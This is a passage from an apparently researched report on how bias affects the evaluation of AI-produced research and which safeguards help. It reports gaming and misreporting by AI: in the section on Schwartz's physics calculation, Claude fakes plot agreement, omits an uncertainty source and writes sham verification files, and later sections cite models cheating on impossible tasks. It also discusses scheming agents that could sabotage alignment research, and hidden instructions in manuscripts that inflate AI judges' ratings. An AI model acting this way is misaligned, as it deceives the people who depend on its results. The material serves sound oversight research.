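The reanalysis answers an important part of the criticism because this time the researchers looked for known phases (distinct crystalline substances) that could explain the peaks and compared their fit with the target's. In all 36 cases, they report, only fits that included the target were satisfactory. This is good evidence that the software usually identified the main product correctly, as long as one accepts the researchers' definition of the target.

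That definition is still disputed. Szymanski and colleagues count either an ordered or a partially disordered version as a success, because the calculations behind the database cannot represent two elements sharing a position. Leeman and colleagues reject this, since disorder can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties. The two sides could therefore disagree about whether A-Lab had made its target even if they agreed on what a sample contained.

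The novelty of the compounds is less disputed. The correction's supplement lists 42 compounds that A-Lab made, may have made, or made after researchers reground or reheated the samples. For 38 of them, Szymanski and colleagues cite an earlier report of the same or a closely related composition, including the 2005 report for MgTi₂NiO₆. In *Navigating Order-(Dis)Order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions*, Yamazaki, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 35 of the reported successes and found that 22 had known disordered relatives. The original analysis should have ruled out disorder in these cases, although a known disordered relative does not prove that A-Lab's sample was disordered.

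X-rays alone may not settle the question for compounds like MgTi₂NiO₆. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends that future robotic laboratories add independent measurements of another kind. Leeman and colleagues suggest neutron diffraction for some of the phosphates, because it can distinguish certain metals that look almost alike in X-ray data.

Later projects have had similar trouble. *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026) describes attempts to make 34 predicted materials by melting the ingredients together in an electric arc. Only three formed a stable ordered structure that nobody had reported before. The paper warns that a compound missing from the main catalogue may appear elsewhere in the literature.

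### Whether expectation caused A-Lab's errors

The record does show uneven scrutiny. Szymanski and colleagues investigated why 17 targets had failed and reground or reheated 11 of those samples, which produced two more successes. They also examined poor fits by hand and sometimes tried a disordered structure. The reanalysis of the reported successes came only after outsiders objected. Birge described a similar pattern in physics.

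But the same behaviour has other explanations. Investigating failures is the obvious way to improve a laboratory. The omission of disorder came from the database and would have occurred whatever anyone hoped to find. Nobody recorded how confident the researchers were about each compound or how long they spent checking it, so it is plausible but unproven that their expectations made them less careful.

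The later analyses were not blind either. Palgrave had criticised the paper in public before he helped to analyse all the compounds, and the A-Lab team had a reputation to defend. Crystallographers who did not know which structure A-Lab had predicted could have compared the two versions more impartially.

### Schwartz's calculation with Claude

In *Vibe physics*, a 2026 post on Anthropic's website, the Harvard physicist Schwartz describes supervising the company's Claude Opus 4.5 model through a calculation in December 2025. He gave it only text instructions and did not edit its files. He already knew the subject and deliberately chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself.

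When electrons and positrons collide, they produce a spray of particles whose shape physicists describe with a number called the C-parameter. Theory predicts how often each value should occur, but the usual approximations fail at a kink in the predicted curve. Schwartz wanted a better prediction there.

Claude produced a 20-page draft in three days. Its equations seemed right, and its plots showed theory agreeing with a computer simulation. Then Schwartz read the draft closely and noticed a term, ln(3), that looked wrong. When he questioned the term, Claude replied that it had been "just masking the problem". He found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the actual errors.

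After more corrections, Schwartz asked for a plot showing the uncertainty in the prediction. He had told Claude to include three sources of uncertainty (hard, jet and soft). Claude left out the hard variations as too large, then altered the curve to make it smoother. Schwartz became suspicious because the plots were "too good".

Leaving out the largest source can make a result look much more precise. Suppose the three sources contribute uncertainties of 8%, 4% and 3%, and a physicist combines them as independent errors:

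√(8² + 4² + 3²) ≈ 9.4%

Without the 8%, the total is √(4² + 3²) = 5%.

Some of Claude's own checks were also worthless. It wrote "verification" documents containing coefficients that were not in the paper. In one program, it simplified a formula so that, in a special case, the output would match the expected answer whether or not the physics was right.

The most serious error was in the central formula, which splits the calculation into parts that physicists can work out separately. Claude had copied part of the formula from a different physical system, and every later result depended on the formula. Schwartz missed this at first because the formula looked natural. He needed hours to confirm the problem, but Claude then corrected it after a short instruction.

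### How he checked the calculation

Schwartz made Claude carry out checks that are standard in his field. One tests whether the prediction depends on an arbitrary scale that physicists introduce during the calculation. Any such dependence should be within the accuracy of the approximation. Another expands the new formula as a series and compares its first terms with a direct calculation. Once Schwartz had explained a check, Claude could do it in about five minutes, and each one revealed mistakes.

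He also had Claude write out every step and gave the work to GPT and Gemini, AI models from OpenAI and Google. The models caught some of one another's errors, and GPT solved an integral that Claude could not. But Schwartz found a few places where all three had missed terms, so agreement between models is weak evidence when they have the same limitations.

Repeating a request helped too, because Claude tended to stop after finding one error. Schwartz advises asking again until it finds nothing new. That can't be the only check, because at one stage Claude found no more errors while the central formula was still wrong.

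### Whether Claude was trying to please him

Schwartz's post is one person's account and was published by the company that makes Claude, although much of it is unflattering to the model. The messages he quotes are good evidence that Claude altered results and claimed to have verified things it had not. His statement that Claude faked results "hoping I wouldn't notice" is an interpretation.

Claude's admissions don't show why it acted as it did, because a model that tends to agree with its user may also agree when accused of cheating. Claude may have copied the usual smoothness of published plots without responding to anything Schwartz wanted. His best evidence for sycophancy is that Claude would give the answer he seemed to want, even without justification, if he pressed it long enough. Claude Opus 4.5 is about a year old, so current models may behave differently.

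It is equally uncertain whether expectation affected Schwartz's own judgement. He accepted a wrong formula because it looked natural, but the error was subtle and he might have missed it anyway. His expectations also helped him, since he knew enough about real calculations to distrust a plot that looked too good.

### Which checks needed an expert

The experts in both cases checked the result against something other than the answer they had been given, but the checks required different amounts of knowledge.

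| Check | What it revealed | Could a less expert evaluator do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for known compounds related to the target | Possible rediscoveries at A-Lab | Largely, with suitable software |
| Fitting the X-ray pattern to known compounds | Other explanations for the same peaks | Partly, because judging a fit takes training |
| Asking other AI models to check the physics | Some errors, but not those all three models missed | Yes, but she might trust their agreement too much |
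| Running standard physics checks | Mistakes in equations and code | Only if someone told her which checks to request |
| Questioning the central formula | The error behind all the later results | Probably not |

Software has made the chemistry checks easier. For three A-Lab targets, Yamazaki and colleagues' program found known disordered relatives that the critics had missed. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) describes another program, which Ceder helped to develop. It tries many combinations of known phases and reports all that fit well, so the user sees rival explanations she may not have thought of. But it is not designed to work out which atoms share a position. It could show that two versions of MgTi₂NiO₆ fit the data, but a specialist would still have to find a way to tell them apart.

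A less expert evaluator might also have caught the false uncertainty plot by checking the code for the three sources Schwartz had requested and noticing that one was missing. This would have required access to the code but no understanding of the theory. A-Lab's critics could work from the X-ray patterns and structure files published with the paper, but a referee who saw only Claude's plot would have had little reason to object, since the correct version looks much the same.

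## Which safeguards work for AI-produced research

The errors at A-Lab and in Schwartz's calculation came to light because an expert became suspicious. An evaluator is least likely to suspect a result she expected, so she needs safeguards that don't depend on her suspicion. Most existing safeguards come from fields in which people did all the research. But an AI agent may have fitted its work to her belief before she starts to read. It can also repeat an analysis with so little effort that she may never learn how many attempts came before the one she sees.

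| Safeguard | Bias it addresses | Direct evidence on AI-produced research |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the source | Judging work by who or what produced it | Some, mostly with AI judges |
| Hiding the hypothesis from the agent | An agent following its user's belief | Mixed |
| Hiding the result from the evaluator | Rating a method by its result | Apparently none |
| Planted tests | Lapses in checking that nobody notices | Good for AI judges, little for people |
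| Fixing the analysis in advance | Changing an analysis to get a result | Two methods, tested by their developers |
| Repeated analyses | Reporting one unusual analysis out of many | One research question |
| Required falsification | Ending the search for errors too early | None for the requirement itself |
| AI judges | Skimming for lack of time | Substantial, including evidence of new biases |
| Formal proof checking | Accepting a faulty proof | Each check is its own evidence, but only in mathematics |

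### Hiding the source

Removing the source label takes almost no effort, but the writing may still reveal whether a person or an AI produced a report. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues (2026) had a human researcher and three AI models each write a one-page plan for each of eight projects, 32 in all. They put all the plans in the same format and used ChatGPT to correct the grammar of the human ones.

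Four human reviewers still correctly identified 79% of the AI-written plans and 72% of the human ones. They took round-number timelines and a lack of citations as signs of AI, and specialist slang as a sign of a person. The reviewers had to guess the source of each plan before rating it, which probably made them look for such signs more than an ordinary reviewer would.

Even perfect blinding to the source would not reveal how an agent selected its analysis. The experts in the forking-paths experiment did not know that AI had done the work, and they passed most of it. A source label can help, because a reader who knows that an agent did the analysis can ask how many other analyses it ran. A journal could require a full record of analyses from every author, human or AI, and still hide the source from reviewers, but this arrangement is untested.

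### Hiding the hypothesis from the agent

An agent can't follow a researcher's belief if she doesn't reveal it. In a minute or two, the political scientist can start a new conversation that doesn't include her draft paper and ask how immigration affects support for welfare, rather than whether it reduces support.

The benefit of hiding a belief from the model is uncertain, because experiments differ on how much stating it matters. When Alizadeh and colleagues added a belief to the prompt, the average estimates stayed the same, so hiding it would have gained little. Batista and Griffiths found a clearer benefit in their number puzzle. People who saw random examples of the rule came across numbers that contradicted their guesses, while those who saw the agents' examples tended not to.

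A neutral question is not enough if the belief reaches the agent another way. In the immigration experiment, every agent received a neutral question but got the belief from its standing instructions. A saved user profile, an old script or a file called "negative_effect_final" could have the same influence.

The expected answer may also be in the agent's training data. In pilot runs by Bertran and colleagues, some agents repeated the published findings about referees and red cards from their training instead of analysing the data. Renaming the variables could hide the topic, but an agent can't choose sensible control variables if nothing identifies the column that measures immigration.

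The evaluator can also run the agent a second time with the opposite hypothesis in the prompt, which would cost a couple of dollars for an analysis like those in the immigration experiment. If the conclusion changes with the prompt, the data alone did not produce it. Agreement between the two runs is less informative, because both could share a bias unrelated to the prompt.

### Hiding the result from the evaluator

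Software can easily hide the estimates, figures and conclusions in an agent's report while an evaluator judges the method. It can also multiply every estimate by a secret +1 or −1, so the evaluator sees the size of the effect but not its direction.

This safeguard works best if the agent has not seen the result either. An agent that has tried a hundred models and kept the one with the most welcome result can describe that model in reasonable terms, and the evaluator will probably approve it. To prevent this, the agent has to write its analysis before it can read the real outcomes. It could work on a copy of the data with the outcomes shuffled among respondents, which would still contain most of the coding errors and missing values that the analysis has to handle.

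Evaluators may be able to infer the direction of a result from the method alone. Miao and colleagues trained a program to predict whether an estimate was positive from a description of the analysis, such as which countries it included and how it measured immigration. Given one analysis with a positive estimate and one with a negative estimate, the program told them apart correctly about 92% of the time. An expert who knows that measuring immigration as a stock usually gives a negative estimate could make a similar guess.

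Nobody seems to have tested this safeguard on AI-produced reports. The case for it comes from Registered Reports and from experiments in which reviewers rated identical methods differently when the results changed.

### One analysis through a full protocol

An evaluator can combine these safeguards. Suppose the political scientist wants to test her belief about immigration, and a colleague agrees to hold the key.

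1. The scientist records that she is 80% sure that immigration reduces support for welfare, which is odds of 4 to 1. She gives her colleague a dated copy.
2. The colleague gives the agent a neutral question and a copy of the survey with shuffled outcomes. The agent writes its code and a rule for its verdict, such as "a negative effect whose 95% interval excludes zero". The colleague locks both and runs the code once on the real data.
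3. The colleague hides the direction of the effect and gives the scientist the report along with several others. Some of these contain planted errors.
4. The scientist reviews them all. For her own question, she also writes down how likely this method is to give a negative finding if her hypothesis is true, and if it is false.
5. The colleague tells her which planted errors she missed. She can now revise the two probabilities.
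6. The colleague reveals the direction of the effect.

In step 4, she might write 80% and 30%. A negative finding would then have a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, and any other finding would have a ratio of 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. In step 5, she learns that she missed more errors than she expected. She should trust her approval of the method less, so she changes the figures to 70% and 40%. The table shows how sure she would be of her hypothesis after each possible result.

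| Her estimate of the method | After a negative finding | After any other finding |
|---|---|---|
| Before she learns what she missed | 91% | 53% |
| After she learns what she missed | 88% | 67% |

An evaluator who learns that her checking was weaker than she thought should change her mind less in response to either result. She also has to commit to both figures, one after the other, before she knows which will apply. If she later blames an unwelcome result on a bad method, the record will show that she approved the method beforehand.

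If she finds a real fault in step 4, the agent can correct it and the colleague can rerun the code, because she still doesn't know the direction. The colleague must not know the direction either, or must at least have no say in whether to rerun the code. Otherwise a colleague who shares her belief could ask for another run after a disappointing result. A short program could do this part of the job.

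The full protocol is untested, although other fields have used most of its parts. It requires a second person and several reviews instead of one, so it makes sense only for results that many people will rely on.

### Known-answer data

Running an agent on shuffled data can show whether it tends to find effects that don't exist. Suppose the political scientist's colleague runs the agent on 20 different shuffles of the survey. If the agent tests one reasonable model each time, about one of the 20 runs should give a significant result by chance. Six or more would occur by chance only about once in 3,000 such tests, so if six runs do, the agent is probably selecting its results. At the cost per run in the immigration experiment, this test would cost about $34. Each run needs a new shuffle, because any single shuffle may contain a coincidental pattern that every run would find.

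Planted errors test the evaluator. If a laboratory or journal plants similar errors in expected and unexpected results, it can measure uneven scrutiny as the difference between two detection rates:

difference = (errors found / errors planted in unexpected results) − (errors found / errors planted in expected results)

A positive difference means the evaluators check unexpected results more thoroughly. If they find 60 of 100 errors in unexpected results and 45 of 100 in expected ones, the difference is 0.15, with a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.29.

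The number of errors needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

Here p and q are the two detection rates. For rates of 60% and 45%, n is about 170 errors per group. More are needed if each report contains several errors, because an evaluator who reads a report carelessly will miss more than one. With five errors per report and a correlation of 0.2 between them, each group would need about 306 errors in 61 reports. Few laboratories review that many reports, so several would have to combine their data.

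Planted errors must also resemble the errors that matter. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. An earlier set of errors had been too easy to find, so Litvak made some of the new ones by deleting information. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. No system found seven of the errors, all of which were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the preregistration details and a statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions.

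An agent that runs a hundred analyses and reports one omits the same kind of information. Planted tests for AI-produced research should therefore include omissions as well as wrong numbers. These tests take up evaluators' time, and someone has to keep a reliable list of the planted errors so that they can remove them all before anyone uses the report.

### Fixing the analysis in advance

Preregistration means publishing a plan before collecting the data, so that researchers can't change the analysis to get a better result. It protects less when the data already exist and an agent needs only 15 minutes for an analysis, because a researcher could run twenty analyses in a morning, choose one, and then preregister it.

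Software can prevent this by controlling when the agent sees the data. *CONFIRM* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system for brain-imaging research. A language model turns a question into a plan that includes the expected direction of the effect, the variables to adjust for and the number of tests. The system locks the plan before anyone reads the outcome data. Ordinary code then calculates the results and determines whether the agent may report a finding.

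In its strictest form, CONFIRM applies five rules. The effect must remain significant after correction for the number of tests, and the analysis must adjust for any measured differences between scanners or hospitals. The study must be large enough to detect a modest effect. At least 60% of reasonable alternative analyses must agree, and the effect must appear again in separate data. The system counts all tests in the agent's log, including undeclared ones. After 100 tests, a common correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.0005.

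Wei and colleagues tested CONFIRM on 150 claims they had deliberately made unsound. For some, they had shuffled the patients' diagnoses. For others, most patients had been scanned at different sites from most healthy people. CONFIRM wrongly supported at most 3% of the claims, while the alternatives, which included AI judges, supported between 23% and 38%. The judges accepted some claims that mistook a difference between sites for a difference between patients and healthy people, even when they had seen evidence of the problem.

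The low error rate involved a trade-off, because CONFIRM supported at most 61% of the claims that earlier research backs. Some of those claims may be false, in which case CONFIRM was right to reject them. The test also favoured CONFIRM, because most of the unsound claims broke a requirement that one of its rules checks. Its performance on flaws that its developers did not anticipate is unknown.

A plan also needs to state the rule for reaching the final verdict. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to favour the hypothesis, its verdicts changed even though its estimates hardly did.

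### Preregistering for the next model

Researchers who use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to label thousands of texts, can reword the prompt until the labels support their claim. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers finish the procedure on current models and then preregister it. The plan must include the exact prompts, settings and statistical tests, how to handle invalid answers, and a rule for which future models qualify. The researchers then run the study on the first qualifying model released after they preregister, so they can't adjust the prompts to suit that model beforehand.

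Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two questions with known answers. One was how many of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated, which was presumably none. The other was how often people had eaten fewer calories on the second of two days, which was about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models. They counted a combination as a successful hack if a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-generated, or chose the second day at least 53% of the time.

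On the next model, 17 of 23 hacks failed for the peer reviews and 32 of 44 failed for the diets. Thomas and colleagues also preregistered their own experiment, in which six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on the new one. The protocol did not noticeably reduce the chance of detecting real effects. A researcher starting on a random day would have waited a median of 10.3 days for the next model.

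The diet result is weaker evidence than it appears, because some of the hacks were probably chance results that would have disappeared anyway. A model guessing at random would choose the second day at least 53 times out of 100 about 31% of the time. Of the 184 valid results, 44 (24%) reached the 53% line, and 12 of those 44 hacks (27%) reached it again on the next model, so hacks were hardly more likely to reach it there than any other result. On the peer reviews, hacks carried over about twice as often as expected by chance, which suggests that some prompts bias several models in the same direction, and the protocol can't stop a prompt that biases all of them.

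The protocol doesn't directly help the political scientist, whose survey answers come from people and already exist. Her closest equivalent would be to lock the agent's analysis and wait for the next wave of the survey, which could take years.

### Repeated analyses and the m-value

Instead of preventing an agent from trying many analyses, an evaluator can find out how unusual the reported one is. The m-value that Miao and colleagues propose is the probability that another reasonable analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one:

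m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses at or below the reported result) and (share at or above it)

A p-value is based on how the result might vary if the same analysis were run on new data, and an m-value on how it might vary if the same data were analyzed differently.

Suppose an evaluator has 200 reasonable analyses of the immigration survey, and the political scientist reports a Z statistic of −3.1. Six of the 200 (3%) give −3.1 or lower, so m is 2 × 0.03 = 0.06. Because only a few analyses give such a strong result in either direction, the evaluator should ask why the scientist chose this one. The scientist may have a good reason, since those six might be the only analyses that adjust for an important difference between countries.

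Because people rarely record the analyses they discard, Miao and colleagues use AI agents to produce the 200 analyses, in a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. A language model writes descriptions of several researchers, some with opposing beliefs and one with no stated belief. Several agents receive each description, and the system logs every analysis they try, not only the one they would report. An AI judge then removes analyses with serious errors. For the immigration question, the procedure started with about 6,000 analyses, kept 4,392 and cost about $100. Anyone can then use the same set to assess other claims about that question.

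The middle 95% of the Z statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so reasonable analyses could support either side with apparent confidence. The middle 95% of the effect sizes covered a range about 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's own confidence interval, so a reader who sees only that interval will greatly underestimate the uncertainty.

Miao and colleagues also calculated m-values for 897 analyses by human teams. If the teams had chosen at random from the agents' set, 5% of their analyses would have had an m-value below 0.05. In fact, 13.5% did, as did 40% of the statistically significant analyses. Miao and colleagues interpret this as a sign of selective reporting, but the teams may instead have made sensible choices that the agents rarely made.

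An m-value depends on the set of analyses behind it, so a bias that the agents share can change it. In the study by Alizadeh and colleagues, 25% of the human teams included Eastern European countries, compared with 10% of Claude Code's runs and 5% of Codex's. Suppose that 40% of analyses with these countries give a Z statistic of at least 2, but only 2% of analyses without them do. Suppose also that a researcher who includes these countries reports a Z of exactly 2.

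| Share of analyses with Eastern Europe | Share with a Z statistic of at least 2 | m-value |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, as with Codex | 3.9% | 0.08 |
| 25%, as with the human teams | 11.5% | 0.23 |

The result looks suspicious compared with the agents' analyses but ordinary compared with the humans'. A shared bias can also make a wrong result look safe. If every agent omits the same important control, the wrong answer will fall near the middle of the distribution and have a high m-value.

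Miao and colleagues repeated the procedure with a different company's agent, and the two agents agreed on 93% of the decisions about whether m was below 0.05. The m-value therefore does not depend much on which of the two agents produced the analyses, but the agents could still share a bias. Alizadeh and colleagues found that the analyses of Claude Code and Codex resembled each other more than either resembled those of the human teams. Adding analyses by people with different training would be a better check, but much more expensive.

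### Required attempts at falsification

Agents can also look for reasons to reject a result. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) propose that every AI-assisted claim based on existing data should come with serious attempts to refute it. If an agent can produce a polished analysis with little effort, it can test other explanations just as easily. Under their proposal, journals would require authors to submit code and data that reviewers could run, and reviewers would use their own agents to attack the main claim. The proposal addresses the tendency to stop looking for errors once a result seems right.

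To show the need for such a rule, Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same US health survey. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no relation. Both succeeded, the first reporting that a rise of 10 nmol/L in vitamin D went with a depression score 0.045 points lower (95% interval 0.023 to 0.068). Converted to the same units, the second agent's estimate was 0.005 points higher, with an interval from 0.050 lower to 0.060 higher.

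The second interval includes the first estimate, so the two results are more compatible than their conclusions imply. The second agent had found an analysis too imprecise to detect such a small effect. A reviewer's agent that looked for this weakness could have reported it in minutes.

Nobody has tested the proposed requirement, and an agent may raise an objection without taking it seriously. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that rejected a hypothesis because no model exceeded 85% accuracy on artificial data the agent had made. In its report, the agent correctly suggested that these data might be harder than real data, but dismissed the idea with irrelevant arguments. Models had reached 100% on an earlier version of the data. Someone other than the agent therefore needs to judge whether its replies to objections are adequate.

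A demand for criticism can also block true claims. When Balani and Panda asked a model to be brutally critical, it nearly always rejected a real effect. A fair test of such a demand would have to count the true claims it blocks as well as the false ones.

### AI judges as substitutes for human evaluators

AI judges may have systematic preferences, even though they don't run out of time and have no theory of their own to defend. In the study by Liu and colleagues, human reviewers gave human-written and AI-written research plans almost identical average scores of about 3.5 out of 5. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, gave the human-written plans similar scores (3.6 and 3.5) but rated the AI-written ones about a point higher, even though older models had written them.

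Favouritism may be only part of the explanation. The scoring guide gave credit for detailed lists of tools, timelines and plans for handling risks, which AI models tend to include without being asked, and the judges may have applied the guide more literally than people did. There were also only eight human plans. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of real peer reviews in which AI-assisted reviews seemed lenient towards AI-assisted papers, but the difference disappeared after adjustment for the papers' quality.

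Leysen and colleagues tested whether AI judges also respond to a statement about how the authors used AI. They took 150 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference and changed only this statement. Six AI judges wrote 23,652 reviews of the different versions. Statements that AI had helped with writing, coding or research advice made no significant difference. A statement that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, with the authors checking each step, lowered the ratings of three judges by 0.1 to 0.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. A statement that AI had done everything lowered the ratings of all six.

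Small differences in ratings can change decisions. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepted the best 27% of papers according to one of three AI judges. Disclosing that an agent had run the experiments raised an accepted paper's chance of rejection by 8 to 18 percentage points more than reviewing it again without the disclosure. This gives authors a reason to understate what the AI did. Conferences could avoid the problem by collecting the disclosure but not showing it to AI judges.

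A judge might reasonably consider an agent's experiments less reliable, just as an evaluator can use what she knows about a laboratory. But these judges lowered their ratings without examining any code or data. It would be better for judges with such doubts to check the work more closely.

AI judges' ratings also agree only weakly with scientists' ratings, and the six judges in this experiment often ranked the papers differently. Leysen and colleagues cite evidence that instructions hidden in a manuscript can raise an AI judge's rating, and that some authors have done this.

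For these reasons, AI judges are probably more useful for finding specific errors than for deciding what to accept. The best model in Litvak's test cost about 30 cents per paper. Running the same model three times did not reveal more errors, but combining all the systems raised the total found from 71 to 93. The systems therefore partly differ in which errors they miss, so a mixed group of judges is more useful than repeated reviews by one.

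Someone still has to read the AI judges' comments. The best model made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, and Litvak did not measure how many were wrong. At five minutes per comment, an evaluator would need more than four hours for each paper. If she checks only the comments on unexpected results, she will bring back the bias that the AI judge was supposed to remove.

### Formal proof checking

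In mathematics, software can replace human judgement of whether a proof is correct. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write proofs in full detail. A small program then checks that every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. It accepts sound proofs and rejects faulty ones, regardless of whether people believe the theorem.

Lean can't check whether a theorem means what its readers think it means. It would accept a proof that every whole number that is both even and odd is prime, which is true only because no such numbers exist. A mistake in a long definition can make an impressive theorem trivially true in the same way, and an evaluator who expected the theorem to be true may not read the definition closely. She still has much less to read, because Lean checks the proof and she only has to check the statement and its definitions.

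Readers can also misinterpret a correct statement. Suppose Lean verifies an AI model's proof that a new method solves certain mathematical problems faster, and some encryption relies on similar problems being hard. Someone who already feared that the encryption was weak could easily read the theorem as proof that the encryption had failed.

In this example, Lean would have shown only that the theorem was true. People would still have to determine whether the method works on the exact problems the encryption uses, and whether it is fast enough to matter.

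A proof checker can verify even less in most science. Lean could confirm the algebra in a calculation like Schwartz's, but if Claude had given it the formula from the wrong physical system as an assumption, Lean could still have accepted every later step. For the immigration survey, Lean could verify a theorem about the statistical method, but not whether the method suits the data.

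## Judging AI-produced safety research

AI agents already do some alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems act as their developers intend. This research includes the question of whether an AI model is safe to release, which no one can settle with a proof checker. The people who judge the agents' work may badly want a particular answer.

### Why developers want AI to do alignment research

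*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes a leading plan for aligning AI systems far more capable than people. Researchers first confirm that their current agent is not scheming, or strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The agent then helps them align its successor and estimate the probability that the successor is not scheming either. If that probability is high enough, the developer deploys the successor, which helps with the next model in the same way.

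Using AI agents for safety research on their successors is attractive because agents work quickly and their research ability grows along with the capabilities of the models they study. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, its predecessor may be able to do the necessary safety research. But a scheming agent could sabotage that research, so mistakenly clearing one scheming model can compromise the work on every later model. If each of ten assessments independently had a 3% chance of clearing a scheming model, the chance of at least one such mistake would be 26% (1 − 0.97¹⁰).

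The developer needs an accurate and favourable assessment. An accurate finding of danger would be valuable, but it could delay a release and waste months of work, so an evaluator at the company may hope that the next model is safe. She may also expect it to be safe, because the last few models passed. She would then be hoping for the same result she expects, whereas Rosenthal's students with "dull" rats hoped for one result and expected another.

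### How convincing research could still be wrong

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that the plan could fail even if no agent tries to sabotage it. The research could contain errors that nobody notices, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the next model was safe.

Bowkis and colleagues start from tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Researchers can't safely test a powerful model where it could do serious harm, so they have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then judge how much these reveal about the powerful one. As evidence that experts misjudge such questions, Bowkis and colleagues cite the nineteenth-century physicists who widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether". The example shows that a whole field can share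 a mistake, but not how often alignment researchers make one. The planted-error experiments, in which reviewers missed most of the errors, are more direct evidence of weak checking, although they used ordinary research.

The next premise is that training leaves the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Suppose an agent makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, or 74 of the 100. If training removes the errors they caught, 8 obvious and 18 subtle errors remain, and the same reviewers will catch only about 9 of these 26.

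The number of missed errors has nevertheless fallen from 26 to 17, so the agent is better than before, unless training has also introduced new errors that look right. The danger is that the reviewers still believe they catch three-quarters of the errors.

Good evidence shows that agents make serious errors, but there is less evidence that reviewers can't find them. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished a task in 29% of samples. They accept that many current errors are relatively easy to catch, but expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to verify, including arguments that people can't follow.

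Agents may also make mistakes that a human reviewer would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under examination that it is being tested. A person can fix this in seconds once they notice it.

Bowkis and colleagues also argue that AI-produced studies will tend to be wrong in the same ways, because the agents share training data and often the same underlying model. Some evidence supports this. All three models missed the same terms in Schwartz's calculation, and Claude Code and Codex produced similar analyses of the immigration survey. It is not known how strongly errors in alignment research are correlated.

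The last premise is that nobody can safely correct a wrong verdict by trial and error. Physicists abandoned the aether after later experiments and a better theory, but a developer who wrongly clears a dangerous model may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake. The premise is a forecast about models powerful enough to cause irreversible harm, and developers can still learn from the failures of current models. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that by September 2026, after several incidents of AI misbehaviour, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some training to improve safety.

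### Why twenty studies may count as three

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming. Someone who treats the papers as independent will conclude that the risk is low. But if all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave, they may all be wrong.

The cost of shared errors is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose that n studies have errors of the same typical size, and that the errors of any two studies have a correlation of ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Averaging the studies reduces the part of the error that is particular to each one, but not the part they share. The average is therefore only as accurate as a smaller number of independent studies:

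effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 20 studies with a correlation of 0.3, this is 20 / 6.7, or about 3.

| Number of studies | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 |

If the studies' errors have a correlation of 0.3, even a million studies would count as fewer than 3.4 independent ones. An agent that produces another 80 studies of the same kind adds less than 0.3 to this effective number, while one study of the same quality with unrelated errors adds 1.

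Suppose an evaluator is 80% sure that a model is safe, and each study alone would double her odds. If she treats 20 such studies as independent, she will multiply her odds by about a million and put the risk at roughly 1 in 4 million. If the 20 studies are only worth three independent ones, she should multiply her odds by about 8, which leaves a risk of about 3%.

Real correlations vary in size, and Bowkis and colleagues do not estimate them. They point out that correlations can change suddenly. If a new model learned to influence its own training, every study that had assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at once.

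Errors can also become correlated when evaluators share an expectation. If they all expect the model to be safe, they may accept favourable studies after a light check and let through errors that arose independently in different studies. A shared expectation similarly weakened the papers that confirmed N-rays.

One proposed remedy is to have an agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies that contain most of its information. People could check these more thoroughly and would have fewer correlations to account for. Bowkis and colleagues suggest scoring each condensed set by how well a separate agent can use it to predict the conclusions of the original research. A high score would show that the set was faithful to the original research, but that research might itself be wrong.

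Existing scalable oversight methods do not solve the problem. They usually break a hard question into easier parts, and some then combine the answers by simple logic. But a safety assessment has to combine uncertain answers whose errors are correlated.

### When the evaluator can guess the answer

An evaluator can sometimes keep a model's answer from influencing her by forming her own view before she reads it. Recchia and colleagues doubt that this would be enough if she can guess the answer. For example, someone judging whether a powerful model is truthful when it claims to be aligned knows in advance what the claim will be. She may already lean towards believing it, because the model is usually right about other things and her institution would welcome a positive result.

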